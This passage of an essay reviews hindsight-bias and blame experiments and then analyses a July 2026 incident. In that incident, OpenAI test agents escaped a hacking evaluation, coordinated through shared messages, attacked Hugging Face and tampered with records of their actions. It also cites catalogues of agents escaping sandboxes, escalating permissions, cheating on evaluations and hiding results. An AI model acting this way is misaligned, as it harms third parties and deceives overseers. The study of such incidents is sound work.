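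This account doesn't easily explain Munnich and colleagues' results with online workers, because the group that usually found the opposite result hardest to explain was also the most surprised by the real one. The evidence for the account also calls for caution, because Lawrence Sanna, who worked on both of the ease experiments, resigned from the University of Michigan after the psychologist Uri Simonsohn raised concerns about implausible data. Retraction Watch's *Retraction eight appears for social psychologist Lawrence Sanna* reports eight retracted papers. That doesn't show that anything is wrong with the hindsight data, but the account would be much more secure if other laboratories had produced its main evidence.

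People also want to avoid blame and protect their self-image. Several studies reviewed by Roese and Vohs found less hindsight bias after bad outcomes than after good ones, including a 1999 study by Louie of people who had bought stocks. But after Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents.

Roese and Vohs offer two ways to reconcile these results. One is that voters are more like bystanders, who lose nothing by calling a defeat predictable. The other is that a bad outcome makes people look for causes, which makes the outcome seem more inevitable, while their wish to avoid blame makes it seem less foreseeable. Either could be true, but an account that can explain both more bias and less is hard to test. Self-protection also can't explain why Israeli students in the 1970s showed hindsight bias about a war in Nepal in 1814.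 Motives probably modify the bias, while the other processes produce most of it.

### Whether the belief changes or only the answer

All these accounts assume that learning the outcome changes what people think. The Heidelberg experiment tested whether it might change only what they say when a researcher shows them the outcome. The researchers gave 90 students two short stories about scientific experiments, each with two possible results, and asked for the probability of each result. For one story, the students answered first without knowing the result, and then again with the result on the page and an instruction to disregard it. For the other story, the result was on the page the first time but not the second. Two weeks later, 64 of the students answered again with no results on the page. The figures are the average probabilities they gave to the reported result.

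| Order | First answer | Second answer, minutes later | Third answer, two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result missing, then shown | 49.8% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| Result shown, then missing | 58.9% | 49.2% | 54.2% |

The students whose second answer averaged 49.2% had read the result a few minutes earlier and still remembered it, but their average was almost exactly the same as for stories whose result they had never seen. The researchers think that people respond to what the question seems to ask for. In their view, people assume they are meant to use a result printed beside the question, even if the instructions tell them not to, and when it is removed they assume they should leave it out.

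This implies that part of the measured bias lies in how people express a judgement, and that changing the question can remove that part. The result doesn't prove that the students recovered their uninformed view. They had been told about hindsight bias at the start, so they may have guessed that the researchers wanted a lower number the second time. Averages can also match even if few individual answers do.

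After two weeks, the students' answers resembled the last ones they had given, whichever order they had followed. They seem to have come to believe answers that they first gave because of how a question was worded. The correction may also have been wearing off, because the final average of 54.2% was not reliably different from the original biased answer of 58.9%.

In *Intentionally Biased*, Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019) argue that people can often ignore an outcome but don't want to. In a task based on one of Fischhoff's, participants estimated how many people would get a multiple-choice question right. About 70% thought that knowing the correct answer would make their estimates more accurate, so they had little reason to ignore it. In another experiment, participants first said whether they would use the answer if they had it, and the researchers then revealed it to some of them at random.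 Only those who had said they would use it showed hindsight bias.

The Heidelberg students do not seem to have made a deliberate choice. After each answer they rated whether it was more like foresight or hindsight, and their ratings did not reliably reflect whether the result had been on the page. Dietvorst and Simonsohn's participants were also guessing what other people would answer, and it is easier to set a fact aside in that task than to recall an opinion from last year. Still, some people who seem unable to ignore an outcome may never have been given a good reason to ignore it.

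### Warnings and reasons

Warning people about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy to apply and one of the least effective. Blank, Musch and Pohl report that warnings have had limited success or have worked only with artificial trivia questions. The Heidelberg researchers explained hindsight bias to all their participants before the first story, but the first answers still differed by nine points depending on whether participants could see the result.

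Giving people a reason to disregard a fact may work better than telling them it could bias them. Dietvorst and Simonsohn ran a mock trial with 571 participants, in which the main evidence was a recorded confession that the police had obtained without a warrant. Guilty votes fell when the judge explained what would follow if courts allowed such searches. The experiment concerned inadmissible evidence rather than knowledge of an outcome, so it supports the remedy only by analogy.

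### Considering how things could have gone differently

Roese and Vohs regard "consider the opposite", in which people explain how an outcome that did not occur could have occurred, as the only remedy that has worked consistently. In a 1988 study by Arkes and colleagues, clinicians read a patient's symptoms and learned which of several diagnoses, such as alcohol withdrawal or Alzheimer's disease, had proved correct. Those who first had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true showed less hindsight bias than those who did not, but they still showed some. Slovic and Fischhoff had found a similar partial reduction in judgements about scientific results.

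The number of alternative outcomes people are asked to list may greatly affect hindsight bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), gave 79 students Fischhoff's story of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Students not told who had won gave each side an average chance of 48.3%. Students told the winner, and asked what they would have thought otherwise, gave that side 58.2%. Those who also listed two ways the other side could have won gave 54.3%, and those who tried to list ten gave 68.0%. Asking for ten alternatives doubled the bias, from about 10 percentage points to about 20.

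Listing two alternatives helped only slightly. The drop from 58.2% to 54.3% could easily have been chance, with about 20 students in each group, so the experiment is better evidence that a long list does harm than that a short one helps. The caution about Sanna's work applies here too. Roese and Vohs recommend considering no more than two or three alternatives, which has little downside even if the backfire effect is unreliable.

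The alternatives should also be plausible. Munnich and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Hirt and colleagues in which people considered other possible winners of a basketball division. Imagining a win by another strong team reduced bias more than imagining a win by a weak one, at least among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and the benefit carried over to judgements about American football and television comedies. People may also need to produce the alternatives themselves. Ash's students read other people's arguments for the losing side, with no sign that this helped them.

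### Seeing what the other person saw

Another remedy is to show people who judge a task what it was like for those who did it. Caltech's *Reducing 20/20 Hindsight Bias* describes an experiment in which volunteers looked at blurry photographs and guessed which ones had people in them. Other volunteers estimated how many had guessed correctly. Those who had already seen a clear version of a photograph greatly overestimated the number, especially when they looked at different parts of the picture from the original viewers. The bias fell when the researchers added moving dots that showed where the original viewers had looked, presumably because the dots drew attention to the places where an uninformed person had searched. Reviewers of a software failure might benefit similarly from reading the logs in the order the operators saw them, although this experiment didn't test that.

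Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that people showed less hindsight bias when they had help retrieving what they had known before learning the outcome. Showing people their earlier answers is a stronger remedy, because they no longer need to reconstruct them. The Heidelberg experiment suggests that feeling sure of one's memory is a poor substitute for seeing those answers. When students said after two weeks that they remembered their earlier answers exactly, their new estimates for the actual result averaged about 68%, compared with about 54% when they only recognised the story.

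However, having recorded an earlier answer may not change how predictable the outcome feels. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, surveyed 351 researchers who were presenting posters at conferences. Whether the presenters had preregistered their studies was unrelated to how expected they found their results afterwards, with a correlation of −0.01. Blank and colleagues had not anticipated this, and Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, quotes their conclusion that researchers have overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But the presenters chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have differed from the rest in other ways. Preregistration also doesn't require researchers to state a probability, or to reread their hypothesis before saying how expected the result was. The survey is therefore a reason not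 to assume that recording a hypothesis protects against hindsight bias, but it doesn't show how much people gain from rereading what they wrote.

### An engineer reading an incident report

None of these experiments used reports of AI failures, so applying them to an engineer who reads one is an inference. A report that traces a failure step by step from a badly set permission to a deleted database will probably make the failure look more predictable than news of the deletion alone would. The effect should be strongest for an engineer who was surprised at first and finds the explanation convincing. If the report can't explain why the agent acted as it did, the engineer is more likely to conclude that nobody could have expected the failure. Both reactions could occur even if the evidence available beforehand was the same.

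The tone of a report may also affect its readers' hindsight bias. In research on encyclopedia-style articles, articles written with hindsight bias increased the bias of readers who already knew about the event. Professional experience may not reduce the bias much. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham found less bias among experts, but Guilbault and colleagues found no link between expertise and bias in a larger set of studies.

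An engineer who wants a fairer view should probably read the documents and logs that the team had before the failure, and then read the explanation. They could then describe two realistic ways the same run might have ended harmlessly, such as the agent stopping at the barrier to ask for permission, or a monitor cutting it off. It would be sensible to do this before telling colleagues how obvious the failure was, because the Heidelberg students were still giving much the same answers two weeks later.

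## Experiments on blame: jurors, judges, doctors and the makers of AI systems

In a negligence case, a judgement about foreseeability can decide who pays for the damage. American courts generally hold people liable if they caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. Jurors must judge that care by what the defendant knew or should have known at the time. Under a common test from Judge Learned Hand, people should take a precaution if it costs less than the harm it would prevent multiplied by the probability of that harm. If jurors overestimate the probability because they know the harm occurred, they may demand precautions that weren't worth their cost beforehand.

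### The drawbridge at Duluth

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested this in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* with 76 Stanford undergraduates. Each student spent about half an hour watching slides and listening to actors playing witnesses. In the story, the city of Duluth had built a drawbridge and had to decide whether to pay an operator in winter, when no boats used the river. If ice or a loose boat got stuck under the bridge and nobody raised it, the river could flood. A meteorologist testified that the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the previous 60 years, though never as high as the new bridge. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters. A retired inspector said it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but couldn't recall the occasions.

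Twenty-five of the students heard the testimony as a planning hearing and decided whether the city should hire the operator. The other 51 heard nearly the same testimony as a trial. In their version, the city had decided against an operator, a barge had jammed under the bridge in the first winter, and the owner of a flooded bakery was suing.

An operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so under Hand's formula the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Both groups learned this rule. The judge also told the trial group to use only the information available when the city decided.

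In the hearing, 24% of the students thought the city should hire an operator, and in the trial, 57% found the city liable for not hiring one. With so few students, the data fit a gap of anywhere from about 11 to 54 percentage points. But mock-juror studies by Hastie and Viscusi in 1998 and by Strohmaier and colleagues in 2021 also found that people who knew about the harm thought it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent.

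The students' estimates of the chance of a flood differed much less between the hearing and the trial than their verdicts did. Kamin and Rachlinski report average estimates separately for students who decided for and against the city, and these imply overall averages of about 9% in the hearing and 13% in the trial. This four-point difference accompanied a 33-point difference in verdicts because the evidence had put the chance so close to the 10% threshold. If the evidence had pointed to 2% or 50%, the same difference in estimates would have changed few verdicts. However, the researchers acknowledge that some students may have chosen a verdict first and then picked an estimate on the side of 10% that fit it.

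In an extra warning, the judge reminded 25 of the trial students that hindsight is 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways the event might have happened differently or not at all. Of these students, 56% found the city liable, compared with 58% of those who got no warning. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit, but there was no sign of one. The students did not have to write down their alternatives, whereas the clinicians in the 1988 experiment by Arkes and colleagues had to give reasons for each diagnosis. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest a verdict form that requires jurors to do something similar.

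Another weakness of the comparison is that a trial invites people to assign blame and a planning hearing doesn't, so the setting may explain part of the gap. The students also decided alone, whereas juries deliberate. This difference matters less because most civil cases settle before trial, on terms that depend on what individual lawyers and clients think of the case. The planning group may also have been the one that erred, since people may underestimate the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. Even then, a defendant who made an ordinary good-faith estimate would still risk losing in court.

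### Judges and doctors

Professional judges show the bias too. In a 2001 study by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 167 US federal magistrate judges read about a lawsuit and learned one of three possible results of the appeal. When asked which result had been most likely, the judges tended to choose the one they had learned. The study measured hindsight bias separately from judgments of fault. The economist Kip Viscusi reported in 1998 that judges were less susceptible than juries. Together, these findings suggest that legal experience reduces the bias without removing it.

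In the best-known study of doctors, *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthesiologists judged the quality of care in 21 cases in which a patient was harmed. The researchers wrote a second version of each case that differed only in whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when a temporary injury became permanent, and rose by 28 points when a permanent one became temporary.

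This is mainly evidence of outcome bias, because the physicians were rating the care, not estimating how likely the injury had been. A severe injury might also have seemed more foreseeable to them, but we can't tell from the ratings how much that affected their judgments. Every version included an injury, so the study measures the effect of the harm's severity, not of knowing that harm occurred. Radiology provides a clearer medical example of hindsight bias. According to AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, radiologists who know what happened to a patient interpret the chest X-ray differently from those who don't.

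*Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of more than 2,000 people, repeated Baron and Hershey's question about the heart operation and again found outcome bias. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision to operate 1.66 on average when the patient lived and 0.88 when he died. The operation seems to have carried an 8% risk in the version where he lived and a 2% risk in the version where he died. If so, people gave the better rating to the riskier operation. In Baron and Hershey's original experiments, people took outcomes into account even though those who were asked thought they shouldn't.

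### Keeping the outcome from the people who judge

Since warnings do so little, some legal scholars want to keep jurors from learning the outcome. Courts often split trials so that the jury decides liability before hearing about damages, and research cited by Kamin and Rachlinski suggests that this may reduce the liability juries assign. An ordinary split can hide how severe an injury was, so it should help with the bias that Caplan and colleagues found, but it does little about hindsight bias because jurors still know an accident happened.

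In 1989 Wexler and Schopp proposed a stricter way to split trials in lawsuits against psychiatrists whose patients later became violent. The jury would judge the decision to release the patient without learning what the patient did afterwards. Kamin and Rachlinski think this may be the only way to remove the bias completely, but they knew of no court that had split a trial for this purpose. Even with such a split, jurors would probably guess from the lawsuit itself that something had gone wrong.

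Outcomes are easier to hide from reviewers outside court. When reviewers classify a possible diagnostic mistake, AHRQ advises hospitals not to tell them what happened to the patient. A company could similarly withhold outcomes by giving reviewers from another team the files on ten agent deployments, only one of which went badly, and asking which ones needed stronger safeguards. This wouldn't work if the reviewers had already read about the incident in the news.

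Some scholars would instead change the legal rule, either by lowering the standard of care or by requiring stronger proof of negligence. This would offset the bias on average, but it would also help defendants who were careless. Hiding outcomes can also remove useful evidence. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, points out that an outcome can be evidence about the quality of a decision, much as Hedden argues, and that courts have no consistent way of deciding when to consider it. For example, if the same safeguard fails in five deployments out of six, a jury that doesn't know this lacks information about whether the safeguard was any good.

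### Who gets the blame when an AI agent does the harm

Several experiments from 2026 measured how people divide responsibility between an AI system and the humans around it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five studies with about 690 people in Britain and the United States. Participants read that investigators had confirmed a break-in at a fictional bank, with losses of millions of dollars. They then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the harm, how much blame it deserved and how far it could have foreseen the outcome.

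In the first study, a user asks an AI system to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. The 50 participants gave the AI an average of 68 for foresight and 78 for blame, compared with 38 and 45 for the user. In the second study, the user explicitly ordered the hacking and the pattern reversed, with the user rated 81 for foresight and the AI 52. Whether the AI chose only the method or also the goal made almost no difference.

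The third study swapped the roles. When a human received the vague suggestion from an AI and decided to hack the bank, participants rated him 94 for blame and 81 for foresight. They rated an AI that had made the same decision 74 and 69. People seem willing to blame an AI system, but they blame a human more for the same act.

The fourth study, the most relevant to disputes over agent failures, added the company that developed the AI. In one story, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest ways to attack banks, the developer released it anyway, and a malicious user ordered the break-in. In the other, the developer had not done proper security tests, the user made an innocent request, and the AI broke in on its own. About 80 people read each story.

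| Party | Foresight, developer had a warning | Blame, developer had a warning | Foresight, developer skipped tests | Blame, developer skipped tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 81 | 78 | 62 | 82 |
| AI system | 53 | 49 | 61 | 68 |
| User | 71 | 88 | 25 | 36 |

Participants thought that the developer with the warning was better able to foresee the harm, but they blamed the developer that hadn't run the tests just as much. They apparently did not accept ignorance as an excuse from a company that should have run them. The comparison is imperfect because the user was malicious in only one of the stories. In the story about the missing tests, experts also say that proper testing could have anticipated the failure, so participants had no reason to ask whether the experts would have said so beforehand.

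The description of the technology may also affect judgments of foresight. In the fifth study, the story explained that the AI consisted of a language model that planned the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When the user made a vague request and the AI chose the method itself, participants rated the user's foresight at 18 on average, compared with 42 for the same request in the second study, where the story treated the AI as one system. An incident report that explains an agent's components could therefore change who seems to have been able to foresee the failure, although the two studies had different participants and their stories differed in some other details.

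Across the five studies, Carro and Lagnado varied who chose the goal and the method, whether a human or an AI did the hacking, whether the developer appeared in the story, and how the story described the AI. The break-in happened in every version. The participants' ratings therefore show how much foresight people attribute to each party when they know about a harm, but not how much that knowledge raised the ratings.

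*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real jury's task. In the study, 199 Americans with university degrees each divided fault in two of four fictional lawsuits. In one lawsuit, a restaurant owner gives an AI agent the password to a server and asks it to fix a slow website. The agent finds the server full and deletes old data without asking. Most of the data belongs to a neighbour's electronics shop, which loses $100,000. The neighbour had set up the shared server and ignored two emails recommending backups.

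Participants could count an action as fault only if it showed a lack of care, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was foreseeable. Harm counted as foreseeable if observers could reasonably expect the same or very similar harm when someone else did the same thing in a slightly different situation. This test didn't depend on what the people in the story knew.

About 36% of the participants assigned some fault to the AI system itself in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, participants moved some of its share to the victim or the user instead of moving all of it to the company that deployed it. Much of this came from participants raising everyone else's share in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim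 or the user received more than a proportional increase. Seeing the agent as the culprit may therefore help the developer and hurt the person whose data the agent deleted.

One participant's answers illustrate how a judgement of foreseeability can follow from the verdict a person wants. In a case about a leaked manuscript, the participant first gave the author 20% of the fault for sharing it carelessly. After learning that a victim with any fault would get no compensation, the participant reduced the author's share to zero and explained that the author could not have foreseen what the editor did. Such changes were rare. Among participants who learned a rule of this kind, 10 of 258 answers crossed a legal threshold afterwards, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned ordinary proportional rules.

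Nguyen and colleagues randomly varied the compensation rule but kept the harm the same for everyone. Their experiment, like the five by Carro and Lagnado, therefore had no foresight group.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to vary only whether an AI failure occurred and then measure how foreseeable people think it was. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) comes close because it varies how many AI errors people see, but it measures how much they use the AI afterwards. The claim that people show hindsight bias about AI agents is therefore a reasonable inference from experiments about wars, floods and medical cases, but nobody knows whether the effect is larger or smaller for AI. It might be smaller if people find an agent's actions too strange to have been expected, or larger if they think a computer program should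 be predictable.

The experiment would be fairly simple to run. Researchers could give everyone the same pre-deployment file on an agent, with its task, permissions and test results. One group would learn nothing more, a second would read that the agent had deleted the customer's data, and a third would read that it had finished the job without trouble. All three would estimate the chance of such a deletion using only the file, say whether a particular safeguard was worth its cost, and rate the developer's decision to deploy.

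The third group is included because Fischhoff and Beyth found so little bias about events that had not happened. To separate outcome bias from hindsight bias, the researchers should also tell some participants in each group the true risk before they rate the decision. If the bias is about as large as the average in earlier research (d = 0.4), a comparison of two groups needs about 100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The researchers should also use several files, because the size of the bias has varied so much from story to story. The study would be worth repeating with engineers, and with a version in which a human contractor deletes the data.

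### Whether erratic behaviour makes every failure foreseeable

A plaintiff may not need to show that anyone could have foreseen an agent's specific action. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, argues that developers already know that AI models behave in unexpected ways, so "erratic behavior is a foreseeable risk". On this view, anyone who deploys a model should take reasonable precautions against such behaviour, if they deploy it at all.

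Rane's main example is a Mississippi case from 1949, United Novelty Co. v. Daniels. A young man was cleaning coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit gas heater, on his employer's instructions. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of one machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, and the machine exploded. Although nobody could have expected the burning rat, the court held the company liable because an explosion was the kind of accident to expect from using gasoline near a flame.

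Some writers expect developers to have an easier time in court. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says negligence may be difficult to prove because agents can cause harm in ways that are hard to predict. But it warns against letting developers claim that they can predict an AI's benefits accurately but can't predict its harms at all.

Rane's argument defeats the common defence that a developer isn't liable because nobody foresaw the exact sequence of events. But it doesn't make every AI failure foreseeable. In the rat case, gasoline near a flame made a fire or an explosion foreseeable. If the rat had bitten a customer instead, the gasoline would have been irrelevant. "Erratic behaviour" describes how an agent might cause harm, not what the harm would be, so it covers everything from a misspelled name to a break-in at another company. If foreseeing erratic behaviour were enough, every harm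 caused by an AI would count as foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer distinguish careful developers from careless ones.

The argument is stronger for a narrower kind of harm. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) calls invented legal citations a foreseeable engineering risk and argues that lawyers who file them can't claim to be surprised. This is convincing because the harm is specific and well known, and a lawyer can prevent it by looking up the citations.

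Hand's formula can help decide how broadly to describe a failure, because it uses the probability of any harm the precaution would prevent. The students in the drawbridge experiment had to estimate the chance of any preventable flood, not the chance that a barge would break loose on a certain night. Suppose an agent could destroy a company's data in 20 independent ways, each with a 1% chance in a given year, and that keeping the backups out of its reach would protect against all of them. The chance that at least one happens in a year is about 18%. If losing the data would cost $100,000, the precaution is worth up to about $18,000 a year. A developer therefore can't justify leaving the backups exposed by pointing out that the particular failure that occurred had only a 1% chance.

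The same calculation can favour the developer. If the only way to prevent a failure was to pay an engineer $200,000 a year to watch the agent at all hours, an 18% chance of losing $100,000 would not justify the expense, even if the loss was foreseeable.

Hindsight can still distort this test, because people choose the precaution after they know what went wrong. Once the cause of a failure has been published, it is easy to name a cheap safeguard that would have stopped it. Beforehand, the developer may have had hundreds of cheap safeguards to choose from, with no way of knowing which would matter, and adopting them all could have been expensive. A fair reviewer would therefore ask whether the evidence the developer had at the time made this safeguard stand out from the others.

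## A case examined: the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is a chance to carry out such a review on a real failure. OpenAI has published an account of what its staff saw in the weeks beforehand, and several well-informed people have written about how surprising they found the incident. All of them knew the outcome when they wrote. But some relevant documents date from before 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, so hindsight can't have shaped them.

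In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test's scoring worked. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems and obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its staff connected the alert to the incident the next day, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road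 ahead* (2026). An unreleased research model carried out most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available, played a smaller part.

### What people claimed, and when

On 22 July Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, said the capability was unsurprising but the details were hard to predict. On 28 July Toner made the broader claim that it was an "open secret" among AI developers that they had long expected an incident like this. On 26 August OpenAI conceded in a technical report that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Cotra's list of five surprises appeared within days of that report. On 31 August the security engineer Horatau (2026) argued in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* that to security professionals the incident looked like a classic failure to isolate untrusted software.

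These writers were reacting to different versions of the story. In late July, the public version was that two models had broken out of a test to steal the answers, and Toner describes "the pair of AIs" doing this. The news that hundreds of agents had cooperated only came out in August. So when Toner wrote that developers had expected "an incident like this", Toner was referring to the simpler July version, and the article isn't evidence that experts expected a swarm.

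Horatau had OpenAI's full explanation available when writing. The experiments on causal explanations suggest that having it would make the break-in look more predictable than it had in July, though we can't tell how much it affected one engineer's opinion.

### Whether the models were known to be capable

Epoch AI's claim rests on test results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a corporate network. It estimated that the same attacks would take human experts several working days. Irregular, a company that evaluates models' hacking skills, found that Sol had discovered previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Epoch AI describes these as earlier results but doesn't date each one, so a sceptical reader would still need to look up the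 dates.

Success at hacking was also a possible result of the July test. The surprise was that the agents hacked a real company.

It is less clear how early anyone could have known this. Mythos and Sol are far above the previous trend on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, so someone who extrapolated that trend before the two models existed would have expected weaker hacking ability. It is fair to call the capability "unsurprising" as of July 2026, but perhaps not as of a year earlier.

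Outsiders had results for Sol but not for the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI describes that model as similar in scale to Sol, so Sol's results are a reasonable guide to its skill. But OpenAI had trained the research model for persistence and for collaboration among agents. Both traits proved very important, and outsiders who judged by Sol had no way to take them into account.

### Whether anyone knew that agents would try

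METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had collected the most relevant public evidence. In May 2026 it published its Frontier Risk Report, about agents that AI companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI contributed their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report catalogued 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents escaped from test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and others invented results or tried to hide what they had done.

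That record dates from two months before the disclosure and describes several things that the agents did in July. It is good evidence that some agent would break out of some test. It is much weaker evidence that this break-in was predictable, because The Decoder's summary doesn't mention attacks on outside companies or cooperation among hundreds of agents.

A count of 44 also doesn't give a rate. A forecaster would need to know how many comparable tasks the companies' agents had carried out, and how many incidents nobody had noticed, to turn the catalogue into a probability. For hypothetical totals between 44,000 and 44 million tasks, the rate of recorded incidents would range from one in a thousand to one in a million.

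Milder forms of cheating were familiar long before that. Hamin and Edelman had discussed the problem by April 2026 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, on the research blog of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI recalls an example from about a decade ago, in which a program meant to finish a boat race learned to circle and collect the same targets instead.

The closest precedent is a strikingly similar case at AISI, which once gave a model a hacking task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described the case on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, but didn't give the date of the test. AISI's staff had presumably learned from it earlier, but the public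 had not, so it can't be treated as a warning that everybody else ignored. A separate incident at AISI, between 25 and 28 July, came too late to have warned anyone.

AISI also reports that every model it checked for cheating attempted it at least some of the time, and that more capable models showed no clear tendency to cheat more or less often. If that holds generally, a model's capability scores don't predict how often it will cheat, and each new model has to be measured separately. OpenAI did this only after the incident, when it built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of evaluation. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Because the set-up made that much difference, someone who knew only that models sometimes cheat had very little basis for estimating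 the risk in July.

### The open secret

Toner's article cites no dated forecast of a break-in. The closest it comes is Toner's testimony to a Senate committee in September 2024. Toner says the testimony included a warning that AI companies were trying to build machines that could outmanoeuvre any human, without knowing whether they would be able to steer them. The testimony is public and predates the break-in by almost two years, but the warning would fit nearly any serious failure of an AI system.

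OpenAI's precautions are better evidence for Toner's view. The company says it designed the network controls around its test agents partly to prevent unauthorised outbound connections. Companies don't usually build barriers against things they consider impossible, so somebody at OpenAI must have thought that an agent might try to reach the internet. Hindsight is less likely to distort this evidence than a recollection, because the barriers were already there in June.

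The same barriers suggest that OpenAI thought they would hold. It describes them as a balance between security and usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". Staff who seriously expected a break-in that summer would probably have pressed for a test environment with no outside connection. They may have done so and been overruled, since organisations do accept risks that their employees can see. Messages or minutes from the time could show whether this happened.

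### What OpenAI's staff had noticed

The company's staff knew far more than the public did. In late May, according to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent taking part in the unauthorised messaging and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to a hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal service. The next day responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline and blocked the weaknesses they had identified. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the activity that led to Hugging Face began a day later.

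Nobody at OpenAI appears to have had all these facts together at the time. Seeing them together makes the break-in look almost inevitable. The company says that the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had identified it eight days earlier. A critic who says that "OpenAI knew" is combining what several groups knew separately, which is easy once a report has put it in order. The critic may still have a fair complaint about how poorly the company shared the information internally.

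OpenAI wrote in its technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post the same day it wrote that they "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), also published that day, said more bluntly that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs. The events readily support "could have". "Should have" assigns fault, and to assess that we would need to know how alarming the signals looked beside everything else the staff were dealing with. The difference may matter to the state attorneys general who are looking into the incident.

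All of this comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, but their investigation did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the company's own response. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not set out to confirm its claims. Outsiders can therefore check what the agents did in July much better than what OpenAI's employees understood in May.

### Cotra's surprise

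Cotra listed five mistaken beliefs, starting with the belief that only a few agents had broken out, perhaps separately. Hundreds had worked together. Cotra had also taken reports that agents were leaving each other notes for a misunderstanding, and then found more than 70,000 messages and files. The third mistake was assuming that most of the attackers were trying to steal an answer key, when most were trying to learn about the scoring. The other two corrections were that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others, and that some went to great lengths to tamper with the records of what they had done.

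Cotra held these beliefs in late July, after OpenAI had announced the break-in and just before the investigation began. They were mistakes about something that had already happened, so we can't infer from the list how likely Cotra would have considered a break-in if asked in June. The list does show how hard the details were to guess. Cotra knew that an attack had occurred and works at METR, which had published its catalogue of 44 incidents two months earlier, but still got them wrong.

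Cotra also wrote the account from memory, about a month after the investigation began, and cites no notes from before the investigation. Because of hindsight bias, Cotra may remember being less surprised than was the case. But Cotra was also trying to convey how serious the incident was, and a sharp contrast between expectation and reality helps do that.

Cotra's forecasts for 2026 were on the blog Planned Obsolescence by May. They give a 10% chance that AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance of an "unrecoverable loss of control", meaning AI systems that even the US military could not stop. The break-in fell far short of that, since OpenAI shut the models down. None of the forecasts covers an agent that escapes from a test and attacks another company. Cotra did write that most likely "nothing too crazy is going to happen" in 2026, which is consistent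 with being surprised in July, but that prediction is too vague to score.

The same post shows that a forecaster can have a prediction on record and still have to reconstruct the reasoning behind it. In December 2024, Cotra predicted that three AI companies' combined annualized revenue would reach about $17 billion a year later, but it was about $30.5 billion. Cotra first thought the error came from misreading the question, then worked out that the forecast must have come from multiplying the starting figure by a growth rate that was too low.

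### An ordinary security failure

Horatau argues that security engineers have struggled with leaky test environments for over 30 years and have learned to assume that any such environment will eventually fail. OpenAI kept its agents in separate containers but let them all reach a shared service, which Horatau considers simply bad design. The security company Recorded Future makes a related argument in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, which describes the attack techniques as largely familiar and blames OpenAI for not monitoring the agents closely enough and not preparing to stop them.

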